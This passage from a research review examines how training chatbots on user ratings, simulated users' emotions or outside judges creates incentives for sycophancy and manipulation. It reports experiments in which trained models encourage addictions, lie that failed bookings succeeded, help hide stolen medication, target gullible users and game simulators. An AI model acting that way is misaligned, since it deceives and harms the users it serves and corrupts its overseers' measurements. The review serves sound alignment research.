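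Half the situations were happy and half unhappy. Participants' ratings depended on which kind they had acted out (F = 43.17, p < 0.001), while annotators' ratings showed no detectable effect (F = 0.87, p = 0.35). The participants' mood may have affected their scores, or the chatbots may have handled one kind of situation worse and only the participants noticed. Since the participants were acting, it isn't clear how much of the assigned emotion they felt.

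The annotators also disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was only 0.11 for the overall rating. If we treat 0.11 as the reliability of one annotator, the average of three has a reliability of 3 × 0.11 / (1 + 2 × 0.11), or about 0.27. We can't expect that average to correlate with anything at more than √0.27, or about 0.52. Noise among the annotators may therefore explain much of the gap. GPT-4's result also supports this explanation, since GPT-4 too had only the log, without the participants' private knowledge or mood.

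A judge that predicts participants' ratings more accurately isn't necessarily better for training, because it also reproduces more of the incentives those ratings create, including any that come from participants' moods.

*Analyzing Differences in Subjective Annotations by Participants and Third-party Annotators* (Komatani, Takeda and Okada, 2023) compares the two groups' ratings of conversations in which Japanese speakers chatted for 15 to 20 minutes with an on-screen character that a hidden person controlled. The participants, and five annotators who watched the videos, answered the same 18 questions about rapport. Across 155 conversations, the annotators' average answers correlated with the participants' at only 0.34. Noise can't explain the gap, because the annotators were fairly consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha of 0.81 to 0.88), which would allow a correlation of about 0.9.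 The match was best on whether the conversation was unsatisfying (0.38) and worst on whether it was cooperative (0.07).

For 60 of the recordings, participants and annotators also scored how much the participant was enjoying each exchange. The correlation between their scores averaged 0.43 and ranged from 0.01 to 0.79 across participants. Komatani and colleagues mention earlier work in which physiological signals improved predictions of the participants' own scores. Part of what annotators miss is therefore a bodily state, which is unsurprising when they are scoring someone else's enjoyment.

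Annotators also seem to make simpler judgements. A single dimension, from good to bad, explained 79% of the variation in their answers to the 18 questions, compared with 48% for participants. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because averaging five annotators' answers smooths out their individual opinions. But Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*. When annotators rated 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another, their scores for satisfaction, trust and willingness to use the service rose and fell together. With about five annotators per conversation, the average score had a reliability of 0.69 for satisfaction but only 0.47 for rapport. More annotators would make these averages more reliable, but wouldn't provide information that is missing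 from the log.

Outsiders are poor at identifying a writer's emotions from text alone. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 123 people label the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts, and had others label the same posts. On F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, annotators who shared the writer's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, those who differed on at least two of these scored 0.28, and language models scored 0.40.

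Posts aren't conversations, but if annotators are equally bad at reading feelings in users' messages, one advantage is that the policy gets less reward for changing those feelings. The noisy thanks in the budget example have the same effect. A language model that reads feelings more accurately gives the policy more reward for changing them.

The participants in these chatbot studies had little at stake. Chu and colleagues studied 51 people who brought their own questions to a search assistant, played by humans who looked up the answers. Users rated each conversation from 0 to 4, and groups of three annotators rated the logs. The annotators' median matched the user's score exactly in 33% of conversations, or 62% with the top two grades combined. The annotators then revised their scores twice, the second time after seeing one another's. Agreement among them (Fleiss' kappa) rose from −0.13 to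 0.40, but exact agreement with users rose only to 36%.

In 33 conversations, the user's score and the annotators' differed by at least two grades, and in 29 of these the user gave the lower score. The most common complaint, from eight users, was that the answers were too short to be useful. Others said that an answer missed the question or was out of date. These users were comparing the answer with what they needed, which suggests that they knew something the annotators didn't. Two users complained about slow replies and one about an aggressive tone, which seems more like irritation. But eight of the 29 gave no reason, and irritation may also lead users to find more fault with an answer's content.

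Users can also be more lenient than outside raters. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020) compares ratings of conversations from the Alexa Prize, a competition between social chatbots. In an outside expert evaluation, 56% of the conversations received a low rating (1 or 2 out of 5), compared with 40% in the users' own ratings. Perhaps people who chat for fun give high ratings when they enjoy the conversation, while people with a question notice when it isn't answered. The two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

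Participants and outsiders can even disagree about a seemingly visible feature of the text. Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025), in *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, had people rate how much they liked a conversation with a language model and how similar its style was to their own. Three annotators then rated about 50 conversations in each of two settings:

| Correlation between participants and annotators | Emotional experiences | Factual topics |
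|---|---|---|
| Liking for the conversation | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Similarity of style | −0.28 | 0.01 |

With so few conversations, each figure could be off by nearly 0.3 in either direction. The participants' own ratings of style and liking were closely correlated, at 0.75 and 0.67. Numaya and colleagues take this as evidence that people like an assistant whose style resembles theirs. Enjoying a conversation could also make people feel that the assistant talks like them. The style rating would then largely reflect a state induced by the conversation, which would explain why annotators can't find the similarity in the text.

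### Separating knowledge from mood

None of these studies shows how much of the gap comes from participants' private knowledge and how much from their induced state. A correlation of 0.32 means that annotators' scores explain about 10% of the variation in participants' ratings. The correlation would be the same whether the other 90% came from participants knowing how well the answer had worked or from their mood. Knowledge and mood also tend to vary together, since someone who knows the answer fixed their boiler is likely to be in a good mood.

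Rating habits also complicate the comparison, since some people give five stars to nearly everything. In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested language models as judges of 6,474 replies that 90 users had rated. When the judge had no information about the user's history, its scores had a correlation of 0.13 with the users' own ratings. The correlation was 0.37 when the judge had a summary of each user's earlier conversations and scores, and its results were then adjusted to that user's usual range.

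Most of this improvement may come from knowing how generously each user scores, because a much simpler method that reused scores from the same user's history reached 0.35. This generosity predates the conversation, so it isn't an induced state, and it doesn't show whether the answer worked. Some of the improvement may still come from private knowledge, since the summary includes what each user tends to want.

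An experiment could separate these influences by changing one at a time. Participants would bring tasks with a result that someone else can check, such as getting a printer to work, and would write down beforehand what they wanted. After the conversation but before the rating, a randomly chosen half would watch a cheerful film clip and the other half a gloomy one. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* describes film as a common and effective way to change mood in the laboratory. The clip can't alter the transcript or the printer, and random assignment would even out participants' rating habits, so a difference in average ratings between the groups would have to come from the participants' state.

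To measure the effect of private knowledge, half the annotators would receive only the log, and the other half would also receive the participant's notes and the checked result. If the better-informed annotators' ratings were much closer to the participants' ratings, missing knowledge would explain that part of the gap between annotators and participants. The notes would have to be written before the conversation, since later notes could convey the participant's mood to the annotator.

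Showing participants a film clip can reveal whether mood affects ratings, but not whether an assistant can raise its ratings by changing their mood. Testing that would require randomly varying the assistant's opening too, with a compliment or a gloomy forecast for some participants and a neutral line for others. If ratings rose while the share of working printers stayed the same, the assistant would have raised its ratings by changing the participants' state. Asking everyone to rate a day later wouldn't isolate the effect of mood, because moods would fade by then but people would also have learned more about whether the answer worked.

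### What the policy knows about its rater

Williams and colleagues give another reason to expect annotators to be harder to game. During a conversation, the model gets information about the user, who may also be the rater. It generally has no information about the annotator who will read the log, so it can't target that person's weaknesses and can only use tactics that work on average across annotators.

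The accountant who sees through praise and the person who takes criticism badly show the difference this makes. With a weight of v = 0.7 on being pleased, their expected scores are:

| Rater | Correction | Praise |
|---|---|---|
| Sees through praise | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Takes criticism badly | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Suppose nine raters in ten see through praise, while the tenth takes criticism badly and would reward praise. A policy that can tell them apart does best by correcting the nine and praising the tenth, for an average score of 0.52. A policy that can't tell them apart has to treat everyone alike. It averages 0.50 by correcting everyone and 0.32 by praising everyone, so it corrects everyone. Praising everyone would score higher only if more than about 47% of raters took criticism badly. A policy that can recognise these raters gains by praising them, however few they are.

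Williams and colleagues make an exception for annotators who chat with the model before rating it, because the model can adapt to what their messages reveal about them. Such annotators are participant raters, even if a company pays them and gives them guidelines. If they invent their requests for the job, they may also have no real need to judge the answer by. The conversation would then affect their mental state as it would any participant's, but they would have little of a participant's private knowledge.

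The argument is weaker when one language model scores every conversation. A tactic then has to work only on that model to succeed on average, and the policy can find one by trial and error during training. The argument also does not cover charm tailored to the user, which an annotator still rewards if she gives weight to the user's thanks.

Training with personalised judges such as Wang and colleagues' would bring back some of the targeting. A judge that scores according to a user's tastes rewards the policy for inferring those tastes from the conversation. This helps if the user likes short answers, but not if the user's past scores show a liking for praise.

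Williams and colleagues expect gaming to be "strictly harder" with outside annotators than with users. That seems right for flattery aimed at one person, but not for false claims that the user can check. The man with the boiler can look at the gauge to see whether the pressure is holding. An annotator can't, so she might rate plausible but useless repair advice higher than he would.

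## Training on a simulated user's emotions and inner ratings

A developer can't directly read the mood of the man with the leaking boiler, so a reward for cheering him up has to rely on his star rating or his words. With a simulated user, the developer can store the mood as a number and use that number as the reward, which makes the reward depend on the user's mental state by design.

### From a simulated emotion to a reward

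In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Tencent to comfort upset people. The simulated users came from SAGE, a benchmark that Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Sentient Agent as a Judge* to test how well models make people feel understood.

Before each conversation, a language model (DeepSeek-V3) receives a character to play. The character has a persona, a troubling event in the background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, such as wanting sincere praise. The model also receives rules for how the character reacts to different kinds of reply, and a starting emotion score e₀ between 0 and 100. The assistant sees none of this. It is told that it is chatting with a friend, and that its goal is to improve the friend's mood or bring the two of them closer.

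After each reply, the simulator works out how the reply made the character feel. It writes down private thoughts and a new score:

(e_t, thoughts) = f(character, conversation so far, e_{t−1})

The simulator then uses that score to write the character's next message. Because the previous score is an input, annoyance can carry over to the next turn even if no message shows it. The conversation ends when the character's goal is met, when the score falls to zero, or after ten turns. The reward for the whole conversation is the final score divided by 100, so a final score of 85 gives a reward of 0.85.

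Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 500 such scenarios and tested it on 100 others. The simulated user's average final emotion score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, and the share of conversations that ended below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.4 on the same test. Qwen's mathematics and coding scores barely changed.

DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing, so these figures mainly show that the model learned to please DeepSeek-V3 in that role. The same model scored 59.6 when tested with a more demanding version of the simulator, which revealed less about its feelings.

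### What is verifiable about an emotion score

The V in RLVER stands for "verifiable". In mathematics, a verifiable reward comes from comparing the model's answer with a known correct one, and the model's wording can't change which answer is correct. Wang and colleagues use the term because the emotion score is deterministic and follows from explicit reasoning about the persona, the conversation and the user's goals. They argue that this avoids the opacity of learned reward models and, with a wide range of simulated users, reduces reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure.

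A deterministic score is repeatable, but it can still be wrong. The scorer is a large neural network, as learned reward models are. Its score can be wrong about how a real person would feel, though in one sense it can't be wrong about the simulated user, who has no feelings apart from the ones the simulator reports. The score also doesn't test whether the person has good reason to feel better. *Echo-N1* (2025), which trains a companion model for much the same purpose, classes the task as "non-verifiable" and uses learned reward models.

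The main evidence that the score tracks something psychological is its correlation of 0.818 with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about the quality of relationships such as counselling. Instead of having people fill in the questionnaire, Zhang, Ma and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rate how well the simulated user's private thoughts matched statements from it. DeepSeek-V3 had also produced those thoughts and the emotion scores, so the correlation shows that the simulator's outputs are consistent with each other.

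Wang and colleagues checked for one kind of hacking and found that high emotion scores didn't come from longer replies. For most of training, one of the models that reasoned before replying wrote less than the version that didn't. They also found that praise and deep empathy became much more common while advice stayed rare. They interpreted this as a move from shallow solutions to real empathy, but one would also expect more praise from a model that had learned to flatter.

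Policies can exploit simulators in ways that wouldn't work on a person. *LOGIGEN* calls this "user simulator hacking". When a policy was trained with a simulator that gave nearly the same response every time, it kept a high score with that simulator but did worse when other models played the user. More varied responses during training largely prevented this. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulators often agree with a model's mistakes, so a policy can learn to get their approval without completing the task.

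Outside judges have similar weaknesses. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained on a small judge's scores learned to write overlong replies and reaffirm details needlessly. Filters stopped some of these tricks, and a reward based on length led to new ones. A stronger judge not used in training was harder to fool.

### Simulated users who want to hear they did nothing wrong

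One of RLVER's eight topics, covering 66 of the 500 training scenarios, is users who believe they are not at fault and want the assistant to agree. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) counts 24.6% of the training users as seeking validation, apparently using a broader definition. The paper tests how training with such users affects a policy that has no access to what each user wants.

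They trained Qwen2.5-7B in RLVER's environment, with a different language model as the simulator, and varied only the share of validation-seekers, from 0 to 50%. They then gave the trained models 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged half of the posters to be at fault. A reply counted as an endorsement if it told the poster they weren't in the wrong and named no fault of theirs.

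The original model endorsed 34% of the at-fault posters. After training without validation-seekers, the figure was 34 to 36%. Each additional 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in training raised it by 3 to 4 points.

Some versions of the posts asked the model to say directly if the poster was in the wrong, but this hardly helped. Across the six training runs with 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers, endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11 points with this request and by 13 without it.

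A simplified calculation shows why a minority can have this effect. Suppose endorsement raises a validation-seeker's final score by 0.40 and lowers anyone else's by 0.10. If a quarter of users are validation-seekers and the policy can't tell who they are, endorsing everyone raises the average score by 0.25 × 0.40 − 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.025. If only a tenth are validation-seekers, it lowers the average by 0.05. In the experiment, users' opening messages were poor evidence of what they wanted, and the policy's behaviour changed gradually.

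Training made the models more willing to endorse posters in general, both those who were at fault and those who weren't. The models could still tell the two groups apart, and the gap between the groups didn't shrink by the usual statistical measure.

When the policy could read each user's goal during training, it learned to endorse validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault. It also learned to endorse at-fault posters with other goals less often than the original model did. This fits the earlier example of a policy that can recognise which raters reward praise.

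Common tests missed the problem. The trained Qwen models scored within about 4 points of the original on a standard sycophancy test, while their endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 6 to 25 points. Other groups had released six usable models after similar empathy training, and five of them also endorsed more at-fault posters who asked for honesty than their base models did. The increase for one of RLVER's own models was 3 to 6 points. These released models differ from their base models in many ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence of the cause. However, that experiment used simulated users and measured only what the assistant wrote, so it doesn't show whether anyone's beliefs changed.

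### Inner ratings against an outside judge

Naous and colleagues at Google Research compared the two sources of reward most directly. They trained one assistant to maximise the private ratings of their simulated user, played by a 4-billion-parameter model. They trained another with the same simulator but took the rewards from a separate 14-billion-parameter judge, which read the conversation and rated each reply.

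Both assistants started from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Each training conversation began with a real user's first message and lasted up to three turns. After training, the assistants answered 1,024 requests from WildBench, a collection of real users' tasks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro checked each answer against a list of 10 to 12 requirements. Naous and colleagues repeated the comparison with an ordinary model that had only been prompted to play the user.

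| Simulated user | Source of the reward | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | None | 28.78% |
| Prompted | Outside judge | 39.79% |
| Prompted | Simulator's own rating | 40.52% |
| Trained on real conversations | Outside judge | 41.08% |
| Trained on real conversations | Simulator's own rating | 41.44% |

With the trained simulator, the difference between the two sources is 0.36 points, which is smaller than the variation between repeated samples from the same assistant. The clear advantage of the simulator's own ratings is that training takes less computation. It took 2.45 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, compared with 5.48 × 10¹⁹ with the judge, because there was no second model to run. Using a smaller judge with 3 billion parameters wasn't a good way to reduce the computation, since the assistant trained on its scores met only 34.82% of the requirements.

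The experiment wasn't designed to detect manipulation and couldn't have detected it, because the test measures whether a single answer follows instructions. The test involves no user whose beliefs or mood could change, so an assistant that had learned to flatter people over three turns could still do well.

The two rewards are also more alike than they seem, since on average the simulator's rating behaves like the score of a judge who reads the log. The rating could still reward misleading answers, because Naous and colleagues taught the simulator to judge only what a user could check at a glance, such as the format or whether the reply covered every part of the request. This is realistic, but an error the user wouldn't notice doesn't lower the assistant's reward. To show whether either reward encourages manipulation, the test would need tasks like the faulty budget, where the pleasing answer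 is wrong, and a check on what the user believes at the end.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues come closer to such a test. RLVER's emotion score is state-dependent in the strict sense, because two users with the same transcript but different hidden intentions can end with different scores. In a further experiment, they replaced that score with a 1-to-10 rating from a judge that read the whole conversation but not the user's profile or the emotion score. The judge's instructions didn't mention agreement.

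When the emotion score was the reward, the model endorsed at-fault posters who asked for honesty 17.4 percentage points more often if half the training users were validation-seekers than if none were. With the judge's rating as the reward, the difference was 13.1 points. When a second model labelled the replies, the differences were 20.8 and 18.4 points. Hiding the user's mental state from the scorer therefore removed only about an eighth to a quarter of the effect.

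Models trained on the judge's ratings without any validation-seekers stayed close to the original, so the judge didn't favour endorsement in itself. But it could read the users' reactions, and its ratings correlated with the hidden emotion scores at 0.76. Zhang, Xie and colleagues think it plausible that the users' hidden preferences affected the ratings through these reactions. A pleased user's thanks raised the score for praising a bad budget in the same way.

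### Rewarding improvement several turns ahead

RLVER gives every reply in a conversation the same final score. Bo and colleagues use their simulator's ability to return to an earlier mental state to estimate what each reply contributed. They continue the conversation for h turns after the reply and measure the change in two scores, one for emotional relief and one for "cognitive growth", such as seeing a problem differently:

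r̂ = (emotional score after h turns − emotional score now, cognitive score after h turns − cognitive score now)

The reward is a weighted sum of the changes in the user's emotional and cognitive scores. The emotional score gets more weight when the user is very agitated or very flat, on the theory that people in those states can't take in much guidance. When the user is moderately aroused, the cognitive score gets more weight.

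Rewarding the model for effects up to two turns ahead worked best. The trained model averaged 79.09 across the two scores, compared with 75.43 when the reward counted only the change from one turn to the next, and 66.88 for RLVER. The gain over the one-turn reward suggests that some replies affect the simulated user only after a delay, and the two-turn reward credits the policy for those effects. Looking three turns ahead did worse, which Bo and colleagues attribute to noise from later replies.

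The new model's lead over RLVER shrank from about 12 points to 3.5 when the simulated users had different patterns of arousal from those in training, so part of the original lead may have come from fitting the training users. However, four human annotators who compared whole conversations preferred the new model to RLVER on most measures.

When a reply improves one score and worsens the other, Bo and colleagues weight both changes by one half. This is meant to stop a gain in one score from making up for harm in the other, but the formula doesn't guarantee that. If a soothing reply raises the emotional score by 4 and lowers the cognitive score by 2, its reward is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is still positive.

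Whether the safeguard helps depends on the user's state. For a very agitated user, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it lowers the reward for this reply from 3.4 to 1. For a user who is ready to think things through, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, it raises the reward from the ordinary formula's 0.8 − 1.6 = −0.8 to 1. In that case, it rewards comfort at the expense of understanding when the user could best use the guidance.

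### Scores for anger and trust

The simulator in *EIBench* tracks two numbers from 0 to 100, one for negative emotion, which its instructions call anger, and one for trust. After each reply, it changes each number by up to 8 points, or 10 in extreme cases. The instructions are meant to keep superficial charm from working. One nice line shouldn't lower anger much, repeating a tactic should have less effect each time, and vague pleasantries should have little effect on an angry user.

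Each scenario has a starting value, a realistic target and a failure value for both anger and trust. If anger starts at 75 with a target of 30 and ends at 57, the assistant has covered 18 of the 45 points and scores 0.4 on anger. Movement towards the failure value gives a negative score. The final reward is the average of the two scores.

Training also scores each reply by the changes it causes in the simulated user. A reply that lowers anger by 6 and raises trust by 4 scores (0.06 + 0.04)/2 = 0.05. The method then subtracts the conversation's average from each score, which shifts credit between replies without changing the total. Qwen3-8B improved from −22.4 to +22.4 on a scale from −100 to 100 with these turn scores, but reached only −4.9 without them.

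The trained model scored +16.6, up from −23.7 before training, when DeepSeek-V4-Pro played the user instead of Qwen3-Max, the simulator used in training, so most of the improvement carried over to an unfamiliar simulator. But each simulator favoured its own model. Qwen3-Max, for example, ranked third of 15 models when it played the user and eleventh when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did.

For the benchmark, people also played the user with two models side by side and chose the better one, in 4,416 comparisons. When Qwen3-Max itself was left out, their ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.82 with that simulator's. This is much better evidence than a simulator's agreement with its own thoughts, although the people were acting out assigned roles and the correlation is between rankings of models, not scores of individual conversations.

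The hardest scenarios require the assistant to calm someone while refusing what they want, and all 15 models scored below zero on them. In one, a customer demands a refund 35 days after a purchase, though the limit is 14 days. The untrained model keeps repeating the policy, and the customer ends with anger at 91 and trust at 8. The trained model asks what went wrong, then promises to request a fix for a missing feature and to credit the customer for the wasted time. This time the customer ends with anger at 52 and trust at 58.

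That looks like good customer service if the credit is real. But the reward depends only on the simulated customer's anger and trust, and this customer has no account to check. An assistant with no power to issue a credit could make the same promise and would probably earn the same score.

### When feeling better is the purpose

An emotional-support assistant is supposed to change how the user feels, so its reward has to distinguish good ways of doing that from bad ones. *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning* (Keerthana and Gupta, 2025) proposes rewarding emotional fit while capping a separate measure of harm. The paper reports no experiments, and someone would still have to decide what counts as harm.

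An assistant can earn an undeserved score by giving the person a false belief that makes them feel better. *EIBench* includes a woman who has lost her job after eight years and can't face telling her family. An assistant could help her work out what to say to them tonight, or it could assure her that the company is bound to take her back. If both replies reduce her despair by the same amount, they earn the same reward. A real person would find out within weeks that the company wasn't going to call, but the simulated conversation ends after at most eight turns, before the reassurance can prove false.

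Another test is whether the assistant gave the person what they asked for. Someone who asks whether they were in the wrong has set a standard before the assistant can influence them. If they were in the wrong and the assistant tells them they weren't, it has failed by that standard, even if they leave happier. The posters who asked for honesty are therefore the clearest cases in Zhang, Xie and colleagues' experiment.

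It is harder to say what the assistant should do for someone who asks only for reassurance, especially when other people are involved. In another *EIBench* scenario, the assistant plays Wei, whose friend Lin is furious with Sam, a mutual friend, and wants Wei to drop Sam from a weekend plan. Wei knows that Sam's mother is in hospital and has promised not to tell anyone. Wei could probably calm Lin quickly by giving in or by breaking the promise. Either would hurt Sam, whose feelings don't count towards the score.

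## Training on simulated thumbs-up from users

At most, some users of a real chatbot press thumbs-up or thumbs-down; they don't report their anger or trust on a scale from 0 to 100. Williams and colleagues simulated this feedback and trained models on it. The models learned to encourage drug use, lie about bookings and agree with extreme political views.

In each round of training, the current model holds thousands of conversations with simulated users. A second language model takes the user's point of view and rates every reply from 1 to 10. Asking the rater for thumbs directly didn't work, because language models were very bad at giving feedback only occasionally. The procedure instead averages the ratings over each conversation, labels the best sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the worst sixteenth thumbs-down, and leaves out the rest. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) then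 makes the model more likely to write the replies in the thumbs-up conversations and less likely to write those in the thumbs-down conversations. KTO suits thumbs data because it doesn't need two replies to the same message. The updated model starts the next round.

Every reply in a labelled conversation gets the same good or bad label, so an early reply can get credit for a later rating.

The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model from Meta. The same model acted as the rater in three of the four settings. In the fourth, Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini because Llama's ratings weren't realistic enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, so none repeated within a run. Harmful behaviour also increased sharply in tests with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

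### What the models learned

| Setting | Turns | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | 1 | The user describes a problem such as gambling or drug use and wants approval | To encourage the habit |
| Booking-assistance | 2 | The user wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool always fails | To say the booking worked, ignore the failure or put the user off |
| Action-advice | 2 | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks |
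| Political-questions | 1 | The user asks about a political topic | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy-talk conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit considers taking medication from work and selling it to buy more tickets. The trained model calls the plan clever and explains how to hide the missing stock.

Before training, the model almost never behaved like this, except sometimes in action-advice. But the booking setting made lying easy to discover. The assistant's instructions said that users can't see error messages and won't know about an error unless the assistant mentions it, and the rater's instructions said that the user doesn't like errors. The experiment therefore shows that training can make a model lie even if it almost never did before, but not that the model would have discovered how to do so without this help.

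The habits sometimes spread to other settings. A model trained only on action-advice consistently lied about bookings when Williams and colleagues tested it there.

The researchers also had a model trained on simulated therapy conversations write out its reasoning before replying. This reasoning usually presented the model's harmful advice as good for the user. In one test, the model was still recommending methamphetamine in 19 of 20 replies even though, according to its notes about the user, thousands of doctors were certain he would die if he took it. Training had never rewarded the written reasoning, and such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at a reply, so it is weak evidence about whether the model intended to manipulate anyone.

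### When only 2% of users reward harm

In the first experiments, every user rewarded the harmful behaviour. This is plausible for bookings, since no user can see the failed tool call, but many people who ask for help with an addiction want an honest answer. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated therapy-talk with a mixture of users. "Gameable" users rated the assistant highly when it approved of the habit, and the others did so when it helped them stop. Before replying, the assistant read notes that described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

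Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their habits while answering everyone else appropriately. The harm to these users hardly depended on how common they were. Williams and colleagues suggest that the number of such users in the training data matters more than their share, just as a model can learn to talk about Paris even if less than 5% of its data is about Paris.

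In a version where half the users were gameable, the only clue in the notes was that these users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the gameable users faster than when the notes described them as gullible, perhaps because a safety-trained model is more careful with users it is told are gullible.

In another version, both kinds of user opened with the same messages, so the assistant had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users. Because it told users apart imperfectly, it also behaved harmfully in 20% of conversations with the others, who would never have rewarded the harm.

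Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed these changes. When 2% of the users were gameable, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's. The test questions lack the cues that set off the harmful behaviour.

### Safety data and a judge with a veto

Williams and colleagues first tried adding public datasets that teach models to prefer safe replies. This did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. But it lowered the therapy-talk model's sycophancy and toxicity scores on standard tests, which could mislead a developer who relied on those tests.

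They then had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and veto the harmful ones before training. They tried giving it a short general instruction, a long list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. In another version, they used the vetoed replies in training as examples of what not to write. The vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best and none removed it everywhere.

In therapy-talk and political-questions, the model learned to produce harmful conversations even though the judge caught most of them. According to Williams and colleagues, this happened because users preferred the slightly more indulgent replies among those the judge considered harmless, and the model extrapolated from these to replies far worse than any it had trained on. By the end, the judge was vetoing almost all of the model's therapy-talk conversations, so it would have been more useful for blocking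 replies after training than for choosing the training data.

In booking-assistance, the judge could see the failed tool calls, and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception. The model stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded and began talking users out of them. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll (2024) gives the example of a user who wants tickets for an international film festival. The assistant remarks that subtitles can be tiring over several films and suggests trying a shorter film first.

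This is harder to catch than a lie, because a considerate adviser might say the same thing. The judge only decided which conversations could be used for training. Users' ratings still determined what the model learned from them, and users still disliked errors. A veto can remove one way of earning a good rating, but the model is still rewarded for any other way that the judge fails to detect.

### Which results involve a changing mental state

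In therapy-talk and political-questions, the conversation ends after one reply, and the rater's instructions fix the user's wishes beforehand. For example, a gameable user with a spending problem "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". The therapy-talk ratings are state-dependent, because two users who write the same message can rate the same reply differently. But no reply can change whether a user wants approval, so the model is rewarded for recognising who wants it, which is a response incentive in Everitt and colleagues' sense, and not for making anyone want it.

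Someone at the talk asked whether a user's gameability could depend on a passing state, as when a hungry person says yes to bacon. Carroll answered that the researchers had set gameability through the users' character traits. A real person might rate a reply higher because they felt relieved to hear what they wanted to hear, but the simulation doesn't represent this effect separately.

The reward for lying about bookings depends on a change in what the user believes. A user who has no ticket thinks they have one, and rates the assistant well because of that. But an annotator who read the same messages without the tool calls would also think the booking had worked, just as Lang and colleagues' evaluator can't see a hidden installation failure. The result supports the claim that ratings reward false beliefs, but it doesn't show whether taking part in the conversation affects ratings differently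 from reading it.

When the assistant tries to talk a user out of booking, it is trying to change what the user wants. But here Williams and colleagues measured only how hard the assistant tried, not how many users lost interest.

Action-advice is the only setting where the user acts, has an experience and then rates differently because of it. In one example, a user stressed by work asks whether online bingo is a safe way to relax. After the assistant replies, another model estimates how likely the user is to try bingo, and the simulation uses that probability to decide at random whether they do. A user who tries it has a good experience and tells the assistant about it. The rater's instructions describe the user as emotional and likely to rate according to how they feel, so the good experience can raise the rating of the assistant's next reply.

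Suppose a cautious first reply gets a rating of 6 and leads 20% of users to try bingo, while an encouraging one gets 5 and leads 80% to try it. The second reply gets 9 from users who have tried bingo and 5 from the rest. The average ratings per reply are

cautious: (6 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 5) / 2 = 5.9

encouraging: (5 + 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 5) / 2 = 6.6

Encouragement gets the higher average rating even though users like it less when they first read it. If bingo went badly and those who tried it rated the second reply only 3, the averages would be 5.3 for caution and 4.2 for encouragement. The incentive therefore depends on assuming that harmful actions feel good at first, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic. They argue that a few users having such experiences would be enough, since the model could learn to recognise those users.

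Ratings from real users give this assumption mixed support. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs data for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Where the distortion had actually happened, the share was still above average for beliefs but substantially below average for value judgements and actions.

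So people may keep approving of an assistant that has misled them, as the users with imaginary bookings did, but rate it lower once they have acted on its influence. The lower ratings may partly reflect how researchers identify these cases, because people who acted against their own values are easiest to identify when they express regret. The data also don't show what a model would learn from these ratings.

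Even in action-advice, the user's feelings appear in the transcript, because the user's second message describes the experience. An outside judge who gave weight to that message could reward the same encouragement. Williams and colleagues never replaced the user's rating with an outsider's in this setting, so it is unclear how much that would have changed.

Slower changes, such as growing trust or dependence, need longer conversations. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as 10 turns, but it was too unstable to produce much more harm than training over one or two. They think their training method was too weak and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods improve, but the failed runs are poor evidence for or against this.

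Their wording fits this reading. They call the behaviour feedback "gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting effects, such as changes in a person's preferences or values. In their view, the models mostly exploited flaws in how users already rated replies.

A simulated user with a lasting mental state would allow a more direct test. One model would train on the user's ratings at the end of each conversation, and another on the ratings of a copy of that user, reset to the starting state, who reads only the assistant's messages. If the first model learned to influence the user's mood and the second didn't, the changed state would probably be the reason. Naous and colleagues see their simulators as a component of future multi-turn training, but their simulated user's private evaluations affect later turns only through the messages. This test would need a simulated user whose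 mood persists even when the user doesn't show it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

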